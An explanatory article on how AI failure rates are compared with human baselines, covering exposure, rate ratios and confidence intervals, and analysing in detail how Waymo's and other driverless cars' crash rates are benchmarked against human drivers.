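# Human baselines for AI failure rates: where "better than humans" can be measured and where it cannot

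## What does it mean to say that an AI system fails less often than people?

A human baseline is the measured rate at which people fail at a task that an AI system also performs. Companies that run driverless cars compare their crashes with those of human drivers, and developers make similar comparisons for AI systems that write software or decide who gets a loan. Since both people and AI systems sometimes fail, a developer who can show that its system fails less often has an answer to critics who point to a particular accident. Showing this requires measurements of both failure rates.

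Whether an AI system fails less often than people is too vague a question to settle without more detail. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), written by people from universities, insurers and developers, including Waymo and Cruise, makes recommendations for studies of driverless-car crashes. Its example of an overly broad research question is "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" (an ADS is an automated driving system), which leaves open which outcomes count and which drivers the study should use. It narrows this to whether a particular ADS has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same geographic area, which a study can answer.

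### Failures, exposure and rates

In a comparison between an AI system and people, a failure is an outcome that the evaluators defined as bad in advance, such as an injury crash, a code change that someone had to undo, or a loan that the borrower did not repay. The definition has to come first because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can pick a flattering one. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard under which a system fails when it stops performing a required function or cannot perform it within set limits. Under the same standard, a fault is a software defect that may lead to a failure when the program encounters it.

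Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or code changes merged. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. A count of failures means very little without exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of reported AI harms doubling in a year. The systems may have got worse, people may have become better at detecting or reporting harm, or use may have doubled.

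Some companies report miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined quarterly reports in which Tesla gave the average number of miles between crashes. Figures in this form are misleading, as Scanlon and colleagues show with two hypothetical cars. One travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, while the second has 50% fewer.

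Suppose a system handles 4 million tasks and fails 12 times, or 3 failures per million. People doing the same kind of work have 30 recorded failures in 5 million tasks, which gives a human baseline of 6 per million. (Crash researchers call this a benchmark, a word that AI researchers mostly use for standard tests.) Dividing the system's rate by the baseline gives the rate ratio, here 3/6 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a ratio below 1 means the system fails less often than people do. Epidemiologists compare rates of disease in the same way. *Measures of Association*, an extract from a US government epidemiology textbook, gives the example of cruise ship passengers in Alaska, who made 11.6 infirmary visits for respiratory illness per 1,000 tourists per week in 1998 and 5.3 the year before, a rate ratio of 2.2.

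The invented system therefore appears to fail half as often as people. But 12 is a small number of failures, and another 4 million tasks might easily have produced 8 or 17. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true values compatible with the observed counts at a stated level, such as 95%. For a rate ratio, a common approximation is to take the logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/30), which is about 0.67, and convert back. This gives an interval from about 0.26 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with a system that fails about a quarter as often as people or almost as often. An exact calculation puts the upper end slightly above 1.

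If researchers repeatedly computed 95% confidence intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. Validity matters because the interval accounts only for chance. If people under-record their failures, or the system gets easier work, the interval will not reflect that bias. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* calls intervals computed from biased data "overconfidence intervals".

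### Five conditions for a valid comparison

The claim that the invented system is twice as good as people holds only under these conditions:

1. Failure means the same thing for the system and for people.
2. Someone has measured exposure on both sides.
3. The system and the people worked under similar conditions.
4. There were enough failures to rule out chance.
5. The comparison group suits the decision at hand.

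The five conditions cover most of what two longer lists have in common. Scanlon and colleagues make fifteen recommendations for crash studies alone. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) want evaluators of any deployed AI system to write an "evaluation contract" that states the assumptions connecting the data to the claim.

The comparison depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the system's log records every failure, but 8 of the 12 were so minor that nobody would have recorded them had a person been responsible. Without those 8, the system has 4 failures in 4 million tasks, or 1 per million, against 6 for people. The rate ratio drops from 0.5 to about 0.17, so the original comparison was unfair to the system. Something close to this happens with cars. Scanlon and colleagues describe an analysis of Waymo's driverless vehicles in which 48%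 of the crashes had an estimated change in speed of less than 1 mile per hour, and many human drivers would never report a bump like that.

Records that depend on users to signal a problem can miss the machine's failures too. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original 2024 answers with answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. AI systems and people may also make different kinds of errors. For legal work, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) includes a requirement that evaluators capture how AI errors differ from typical human ones. In that paper, a representative of pro-bono organizations complained that the tools are "confidently wrong"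 and that people see them as more reliable, which presumably makes a wrong answer harder to catch.

Exposure data are often missing altogether. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered manufacturers to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving, but not the miles driven. Goodall points out that researchers therefore need mileage from another source to calculate or compare crash rates. For human drivers, nobody records the occasions when they could have crashed but didn't. The World Economic Forum's *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, a 2018 essay by a human-factors researcher, asks whether people have one collision per billion chances to crash or one per trillion.

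Even with good records, someone has to choose the unit for calculating a failure rate. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output, every decision in which a clinician responds to the AI's recommendation, and every patient encounter in which the AI is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same number of harmed patients would give a far lower rate per output than per encounter. A human baseline would need the same unit, but doctors produce no obvious equivalent of a background risk score that nobody reads. Decisions seem the most promising unit because doctors make them with and without AI. Whatever the unit, the system's operator is often the only party with the data, and it has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication, but they do not think the operator's position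 makes its analysis invalid.

Similar conditions matter just as much. Suppose the original 12 failures were all serious enough to count, but the system got only easy tasks. If people fail 6 times per million on the full mix of work but 3 times per million on the easy part, the fair ratio is 3/3 = 1, and the system's advantage disappears. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, is a real example of use under narrower conditions. Before November 2022, drivers used it almost exclusively on freeways, according to Goodall, so comparing it with driving on all roads mixes the effect of the software with the effect of where people switch it on. The World Economic Forum essay raises the same problem with early self-driving data, much of which came from good weather in western US states, while the human figures included driving in pouring rain and snow.

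Both problems can affect the same data. If 8 of the 12 failures are trivial and the tasks were easy, the AI system's rate is 1 per million against 3 for people, a ratio of 0.33, provided that the human figure counts failures of the same seriousness. The same twelve failures can therefore give a ratio of 0.5 with neither correction, 0.17 or 1 with one, and 0.33 with both. All four ratios are arithmetically correct, so a published ratio is of little use without an account of the corrections behind it.

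Corrections also reduce the data available. Removing the trivial failures leaves the system with only 4, and the interval around 0.17 runs from about 0.06 to 0.47. Its upper end is about eight times its lower end, compared with a bit less than four times for the original interval. The whole interval is still below 1 here, but with less data it might not be. With a third of the original experience and the same failure rates, there would be 4 failures against 10. The ratio would still be 0.5, but the interval would run from about 0.16 to 1.6, which is compatible with a system considerably worse than people.

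The choice of comparison group depends on how the answer will be used. Lin and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working back to the evidence, whereas evaluators commonly start from whatever data they have. The human rate of 6 per million is an average. If the system would replace a specialist who fails twice per million, then a system that fails 3 times per million would increase failures, even though it beats the average. Researchers who test AI against people often face this problem. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, who are often graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers because they are easy to recruit. Such a sample may be fine for roughly estimating a task's difficulty, but it is a poor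 guide to whether a hospital should replace its radiologists.

### Test scores, errors at work and harm

"Better than humans" can mean that a system scores higher than people on a test, that it makes fewer errors at work, or that it does less harm. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A test has the advantage of controlled conditions, but its tasks may be quite different from real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent that produced functional code which needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A test that checks only whether the code runs would mark it as a success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks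 they can do reliably. Tests also often lack a human baseline. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found one in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of those 49 reports, one gave a time limit for the people tested and one gave the screen resolution, so a reader can seldom tell whether the people and the models faced the same task.

A system that makes fewer errors does not necessarily do less harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. They use a formula from risk analysis instead, in which risk is the probability that the agent violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. Suppose that each failure of the invented system costs $10,000 and each human failure costs $1,000. Per million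 tasks, the system's 3 failures would cost $30,000, five times the $6,000 cost of the 6 human failures.

An average failure rate can hide how severe the failures are, and a rate ratio of 0.5 does not show who is harmed. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise look good. Scanlon and colleagues warn that a given percentage cut in minor crashes does not imply the same cut in severe ones, which have partly different causes. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) call "safer than a human driver" a superficial metric and point out that total risk can fall while some of it moves to other people.

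### How driving, coding and credit compare

Driving comes closest to meeting the five conditions. Santoro calls it the one AI domain where the missing-denominator problem largely does not exist, although police records miss many minor human crashes. Coding agents edit code, run commands and submit changes with little human direction. They leave detailed records, but programmers disagree about what counts as a fault. Credit models predict whether applicants will repay, but lenders never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. The verdicts below are rough.

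| Condition | Driving | Coding agents | Credit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same definition of failure | Partly | Partly | Yes, for default |
| Known exposure on both sides | Yes | Partly | Partly: approved loans only |
| Similar conditions | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Enough failures | Yes for common crashes, doubtful for deaths | Yes for ordinary faults, no for rare destructive acts | Usually |
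| Suitable comparison group | Disputed | Partly | Rarely |

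## How is the human crash rate measured?

For driving, the human baseline is the number of vehicles that police recorded in crashes divided by the miles that people drove. Both numbers are public in the United States, but nobody collected them for comparison with driverless cars. The police records cover trucks and motorcycles as well as cars, and freeways as well as city streets. The driverless taxis that researchers have studied are passenger cars that mostly stay off freeways, so most of the work is narrowing the human data to the kind of driving those taxis do.

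### From police files to a rate

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, did this for San Francisco, Los Angeles County and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. All the authors work for Waymo, and John Scanlon also led the RAVE checklist, but they used only public data. They took the crashes of 2022 from state police files and the mileage from state estimates, which rest on traffic counts. San Francisco shows how much each step matters:

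| San Francisco, 2022 | Count | Million miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 5,809 | 2,239 | 2.6 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.2 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.4 |
| Passenger vehicles on surface streets | 5,049 | 862 | 5.9 |

The first step is to convert crashes to crashed vehicles. A company counts every time one of its cars crashes, so the human rate has to include every crashed car too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Nationally there are about 1.8 vehicles per police-reported crash, so dividing crashes by miles understates the human rate by more than 40%. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier studies that made this mistake.

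Leaving out freeways has a large effect in San Francisco because freeways there carry more than half of the passenger-vehicle mileage but account for only about 40% of the crashed vehicles. Together, the steps more than double the human rate. Each step makes a driverless fleet look better, which is a reason to check it but not to reject it. For example, a fleet that stays off freeways should be compared with human driving off freeways.

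The San Francisco figure is probably still too low. California requires police forces to report injury crashes to the state but not crashes that only damaged property, and some forces report few or none of those. Injury crashes account for 68% of the crashed vehicles in the San Francisco figure, compared with 29% both in Maricopa County and nationally. Many of San Francisco's minor crashes probably never reached the state file, so injury crashes are the more reliable outcome to compare there.

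### Weighting by where the fleet drives

A taxi fleet goes where its customers are, which is often downtown, and crash rates vary a lot within a county. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, also from Waymo, divided each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each cell. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the fleet's mileage instead of by human mileage:

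baseline = sum over cells of (fleet miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ total fleet miles

Suppose people in a county do 80% of their driving in quiet areas, where they have 2 crashes per million miles, and 20% in busy areas, where they have 10. The county's human crash rate is 3.6 per million miles. If an AI-driven fleet splits its miles equally between quiet and busy areas, the human rate weighted to match the fleet's driving is 6. A fleet with 4.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than people when compared with the county rate, but better when compared with the weighted rate.

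Chen and colleagues weighted the human baseline using data from 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. In San Francisco, this raised the baseline for police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase was 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Maricopa County. The baseline for crashes with serious injuries rose by 47% in San Francisco but did not clearly change in Los Angeles.

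Weighting can also make the comparison harder for a fleet. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so the weighted baseline was below the county average. Comparing Waymo with the whole county would have made it look safer.

The road-by-road traffic data leave out local streets, so a cell where people drive mainly on such streets may look more dangerous than it is. The adjustment for location also doesn't account for time of day. In San Francisco, 40% of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% of human miles. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for time of day alone, the baseline rose by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. They had to use traffic estimates from 2016, and they could not combine the two adjustments because the mileage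 by cell is an annual average. Waymo's safety page adjusts only for location, which probably leaves the human baseline for San Francisco slightly too low.

### Crashes that nobody reports

The usual correction for crashes missing from police files comes from a 2023 report by Blincoe and colleagues for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They combined police records, insurance records, a telephone survey and other sources, and estimated that about 32% of non-fatal injury crashes go unreported. If so, police files contain 68% of these crashes, and the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68; adding 32% to the recorded rate would give too low a figure. In San Francisco, the correction raises the injury baseline on surface streets from 3.98 to 5.82 per million miles, before any weighting by location.

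Waymo's page gives two figures for the share of damage-only crashes that go unreported, 60% in the methods section and 69.7% in an answer further down, and attributes both to Blincoe and colleagues. The 69.7% is very likely a misprint. In the 2023 baseline paper, Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the national count of vehicles in damage-only crashes from about 6.19 million recorded to 15.35 million, which implies that 59.7% were missing from the records. Using 69.7% would not affect Waymo's injury comparison, but it would raise the national rate for all crashes from 8.9 to about 11.3 per million miles.

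Even the right figure is uncertain. The telephone survey set no minimum for damage, and its data are more than a decade old. Blanco and colleagues (2016) used cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and estimated that 84% of damage-only crashes go unreported. Their estimate raises San Francisco's rate for crashes of any severity from 10.5 to 17.6 per million miles. *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, from Cruise, which then ran driverless taxis, gives a rate of 64.9 for human ride-hail drivers in the same city, based on 5.6 million miles of recorded driving. Scanlon and colleagues could not tell how minor an event had to be for that study to leave it out. The human baseline for one city therefore ranges from 5.9 to 64.9 crashes per million miles, depending largely on what counts as a crash, so claims about minor crashes deserve very little trust.

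Waymo does not correct its human baselines for unreported crashes that involve airbag deployments or serious injuries. It has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, and people are less likely to leave a severe crash unreported, but some severe crashes are still missing from police data. A San Francisco project compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. It counted any visit to a trauma centre as severe, which is broader than the police category. Leaving these crashes out makes the human rate too low and the rate ratio too high, which biases the comparison against the driverless car. Waymo's handling of its own crashes has the opposite effect, because it counts a serious injury only once it has the police report and lists the case as unknown until then.

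The 32% correction for injury crashes could bias the comparison in either direction, because it is a national average and reporting habits differ between places. If people in San Francisco report more of their injury crashes than Americans generally do, dividing by 0.68 overstates the human crash rate there.

### How far location moves the baseline

Waymo publishes human baselines for injury crashes, corrected for underreporting and weighted by location, of 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with 2.2 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 13% higher than the human baseline in Phoenix, 12% lower in Los Angeles and 67% lower in San Francisco.

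San Francisco's streets are 3.4 times as dangerous as Phoenix's by one measure, but the baselines for airbag deployments are much closer, at 1.93 for San Francisco and 1.32 for Phoenix. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists may explain part of the difference between the two measures, since they can injure someone without setting off an airbag.

A baseline that combines several cities depends on how the fleet's miles are split among them. Waymo's combined baseline of 3.77 is the average of its city baselines, including those for Austin and Atlanta, weighted by its mileage in each. If half of its Phoenix miles had been in San Francisco, the combined baseline would have been about 4.6, even with no change in how anyone drove. The city baselines also change over time. Multiplying the 2022 county rates by the adjustments of Chen and colleagues would give about 2.2 for Phoenix, 3.0 for Los Angeles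 and 8.0 for San Francisco. These are all higher than the current figures, probably because the fleet has since spread into quieter areas.

A national average is a poor substitute for a local baseline. The corrected national rate on surface streets is 1.76 injury crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the San Francisco baseline. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues criticise researchers who judge local fleets by ready-made national statistics in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Waymo has an obvious interest in that criticism, but the gap between the national and San Francisco rates supports it.

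### What operators have to report

The crash counts for driverless cars come from reports required by NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. The order originally made operators report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, property damage, injury or death, with no minimum amount of damage. The damage thresholds for human drivers are much higher. A crash must cause $1,000 of damage in California or $300 in Arizona, and in Pennsylvania a vehicle must need towing. Driverless cars also have sensors that detect small bumps, and the companies that operate them are legally required to report those bumps.

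The federal files therefore contain many trivial events. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Others ran over small debris or made contact with the arm of a parking gate. Operators must also report crashes to which their car may have contributed without touching anything, whereas police files usually list only the vehicles that made contact. Waymo removes these no-contact cases, and those in which its car was legally parked, before comparing its crashes with those of human drivers.

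NHTSA's third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, brought its crash-reporting thresholds closer to those for police reports. A company's count of minor crashes could therefore have fallen that summer without any change in its driving, and a trend line that spans June 2025 combines counts made under two definitions. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments should be less affected, since operators must still report those. The amendment also removed the zip code from the form, which made it harder to check where crashes happened until NHTSA restored it in September.

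Researchers can close the gap by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count or by excluding minor crashes from the operators' reports. The first approach assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the small ones that operators report, which Teoh and colleagues regard as reasonable but unproven. They took the second approach, reading each report and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the reports. This method avoids uncertain correction factors, but it depends on the readers' judgement and becomes impractical as fleets grow.

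### What the RAVE checklist requires

The RAVE checklist is meant to keep such choices from deciding the result. Scanlon and colleagues break its fifteen recommendations into smaller items and mark most of them as required or recommended. The checklist requires researchers to address differences in reporting and to use the same units on both sides of the comparison, but only recommends addressing differences in driving conditions. This seems too lenient when location alone changes the San Francisco baseline by 38%, though they may have considered that researchers seldom have the data.

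The checklist also requires researchers to choose the option that makes the driverless car look worse when the data are unclear, so that the study does not overstate the car's safety. In one study of Waymo's cars, for example, a crash counted as police-reported if the form gave "Yes" or "Unknown" for a police investigation. Several such choices together produce a lower limit for the system's advantage, not a best estimate, so the recommendation to calculate the result in more than one way is just as useful. A study of injury crashes can give the human rate with and without the correction for underreporting (5.82 and 3.98 in San Francisco), so that readers can see whether the conclusion holds either way.

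Finally, the checklist favours outcomes that researchers can observe directly, such as a deployed airbag. Scanlon and colleagues warn that towing, though also observable, can be misleading. People usually call a tow truck because the car no longer drives, but a driverless car may need one because a light knock disabled a sensor.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Calculating any of these rates requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead studies what kinds of crashes driverless cars have when they do crash. This requires no mileage data, so the study could include every company that reports to NHTSA.

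Jang identified 2,450 separate crashes from 2021 to August 2026 in 3,773 federal filings. Of these, 828 occurred in 2021–2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported human crashes was available. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes into the national sample's crash types based on the operators' descriptions. Jang then applied two tests to remove trivial events. One kept crashes with a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both tests.

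Two differences passed. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, between 23% and 46% of their share of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model tended to put too many crashes in that group, so correcting its errors makes the difference larger. For turning crashes, Jang had no independent record against which to check the model's classifications. A rough check using only the vehicles' recorded movements still showed a difference in the main comparisons, but not after Jang weighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

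Jang stresses that shares of crashes are not crash rates. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them involving a single vehicle. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has the same number of each type, plus 100 more crashes in which other drivers hit it. Its single-vehicle share is 10% instead of 20%, although it is no better at staying on the road. For Waymo, the studies that use mileage agree with Jang's results, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody can check this for the other operators.

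Jang comes closer to a rate for rear-end crashes. In a two-vehicle crash of this kind, one vehicle strikes the other, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). The method uses how often cars are struck as a stand-in for exposure, which fails if driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues had already called this family of methods "likely ill-suited" to automated driving, because the system controls everything the car does and no type of crash can be assumed to be independent of it. Jang looked for one sign of abrupt braking, an unusual number of driverless cars standing still when hit from behind, and did not find it. This is some reassurance, but a car that brakes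 hard may still be moving when it is hit.

In the same study, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the driverless car was more often the stationary one that was hit. Companies tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting these tows as a sign of severity therefore suggested two weaknesses that probably do not exist. When Jang counted every tow, crashes while reversing seemed to be 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human crashes, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way 2.2 times as common. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34.

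The field that shows who was driving is also easy to misread, because companies fill it in differently. Waymo enters "None" for a driverless trip, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "None" to find driverless crashes returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, so a researcher could mistake a result about Waymo for a result about the industry.

Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but about half of the driverless cars in Jang's data had nobody on board when they crashed. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the original gap. This estimate rests on only 80 crashes with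 passengers and 87 without, and trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed from trips between customers.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. Fewer people get hurt when a car is empty, which matters to a city that counts injuries, but that reduction doesn't come from better driving by the software. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so comparing airbag deployments avoids the problem. Injury comparisons are harder to correct because the federal form gives only the worst injury in each crash, so researchers cannot simply subtract injuries to people in the car.

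## What do the comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers show?

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own figures, a study by an insurers' research institute and a set of insurance claims all show this, though the size of the difference varies. There isn't yet enough public data to make the comparison for other companies or for freeways.

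### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its page gives percentages and numbers of crashes avoided, which imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
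|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The intervals come from an exact calculation on the implied counts and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so chance barely affects the human rate.

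Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between Waymo's 3 serious crashes and the 58 expected of human drivers, even though 3 is a small number. Delays in the records are a better reason for caution, because some recent cases may still be missing while Waymo waits for police reports. An earlier edition of Waymo's page gave a reduction of 92%, or 35 fewer serious crashes, which implies 3 against an expected 38. Waymo's count therefore stayed at 3 while the expected human count rose by 20.

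The injury result depends more on the baseline. Without the correction for human crashes that nobody reported to the police, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. In a September post, Waymo (2026) rightly calls its figure of 841 prevented injury crashes an estimate, and that figure would be about 513 without the correction.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because they have no passengers to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. But empty seats don't affect the number of airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%, so they probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

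Empty miles matter more for someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its cars would have about 1.35 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate instead of 82%. This adjustment doesn't suit a comparison with human taxi drivers, who also drive empty between customers. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This seems to be a mistake that understates its case, because at its current rate, a Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

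### The weaker result for rear-end crashes

Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sets out the eleven types used on Waymo's page. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

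Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected for human drivers, a reduction of only 48% (95% confidence interval 36% to 58%). Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the expected human ones. Without them, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 89%. The reduction is also small for head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, at 9 against 13, but with so few crashes the difference could easily be due to chance.

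Waymo's page combines rear-end crashes in which its car hit another vehicle with those in which another vehicle hit its car. Teoh and colleagues separated them for two-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, 40% less often than they ran into human drivers, but the confidence interval for that rate ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the two rates may be about the same.

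The airbag data fit this explanation. The Waymo's own airbags deployed in only about 13 of the 80 crashes in which any airbag deployed, whereas a human-driven car's own airbags deploy in about two-thirds of such crashes. A rear-end collision is more likely to set off the front airbags of the car behind.

### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports that several companies had filed on automated vehicles. These reports described 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed 239 incidents in which the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or, in their judgment, no crash had happened. They removed two more that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes.

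The researchers ignored the cars' expensive sensors and company names when judging which of these crashes a person would have reported. They counted any airbag deployment as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers usually judged that nobody would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 of the 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both, for a total of 159, or 22%.

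Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of the 159 crashes, and 64 of those 89 happened without a human driver. Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% fewer crashes per mile.

The result depends far more on which crashes are counted than on chance. The sample of 736 included 372 crashes of driverless Waymos. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 "yes" cases would put it 88% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to avoid making the cars look safer than they are.

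As a check, the researchers looked at how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that their count of reportable crashes was, if anything, too high. That is doubtful, because these percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted as reportable. But raising Waymo's count in proportion would make little difference, since its crash rate would still be 64% lower than the human rate.

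The 68% reduction is nearly the same when each city's human crash rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there. This weighting matters because Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles in the study but only 10% of Waymo's. With it, human drivers would be expected to have 192 crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The study's method and choice of human data are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. Teoh and his colleague David Kidd also worked with Waymo employees on the RAVE checklist. In 2024, another driverless-car company, Cruise, entered a consent order with the federal regulator after failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Concealing many injury crashes would be a large legal risk, and nothing suggests that Waymo does it, but a second research team using the same reports wouldn't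 detect it.

### Results by city

The first five columns of figures in the table below come from Teoh and colleagues and cover driving through the end of 2024. The last column comes from Waymo's page and covers driving through June 2026.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference, all reportable crashes | Difference, injury crashes | Waymo's figure for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
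| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −75% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% | −65% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | No Waymo injury crashes | −84% |

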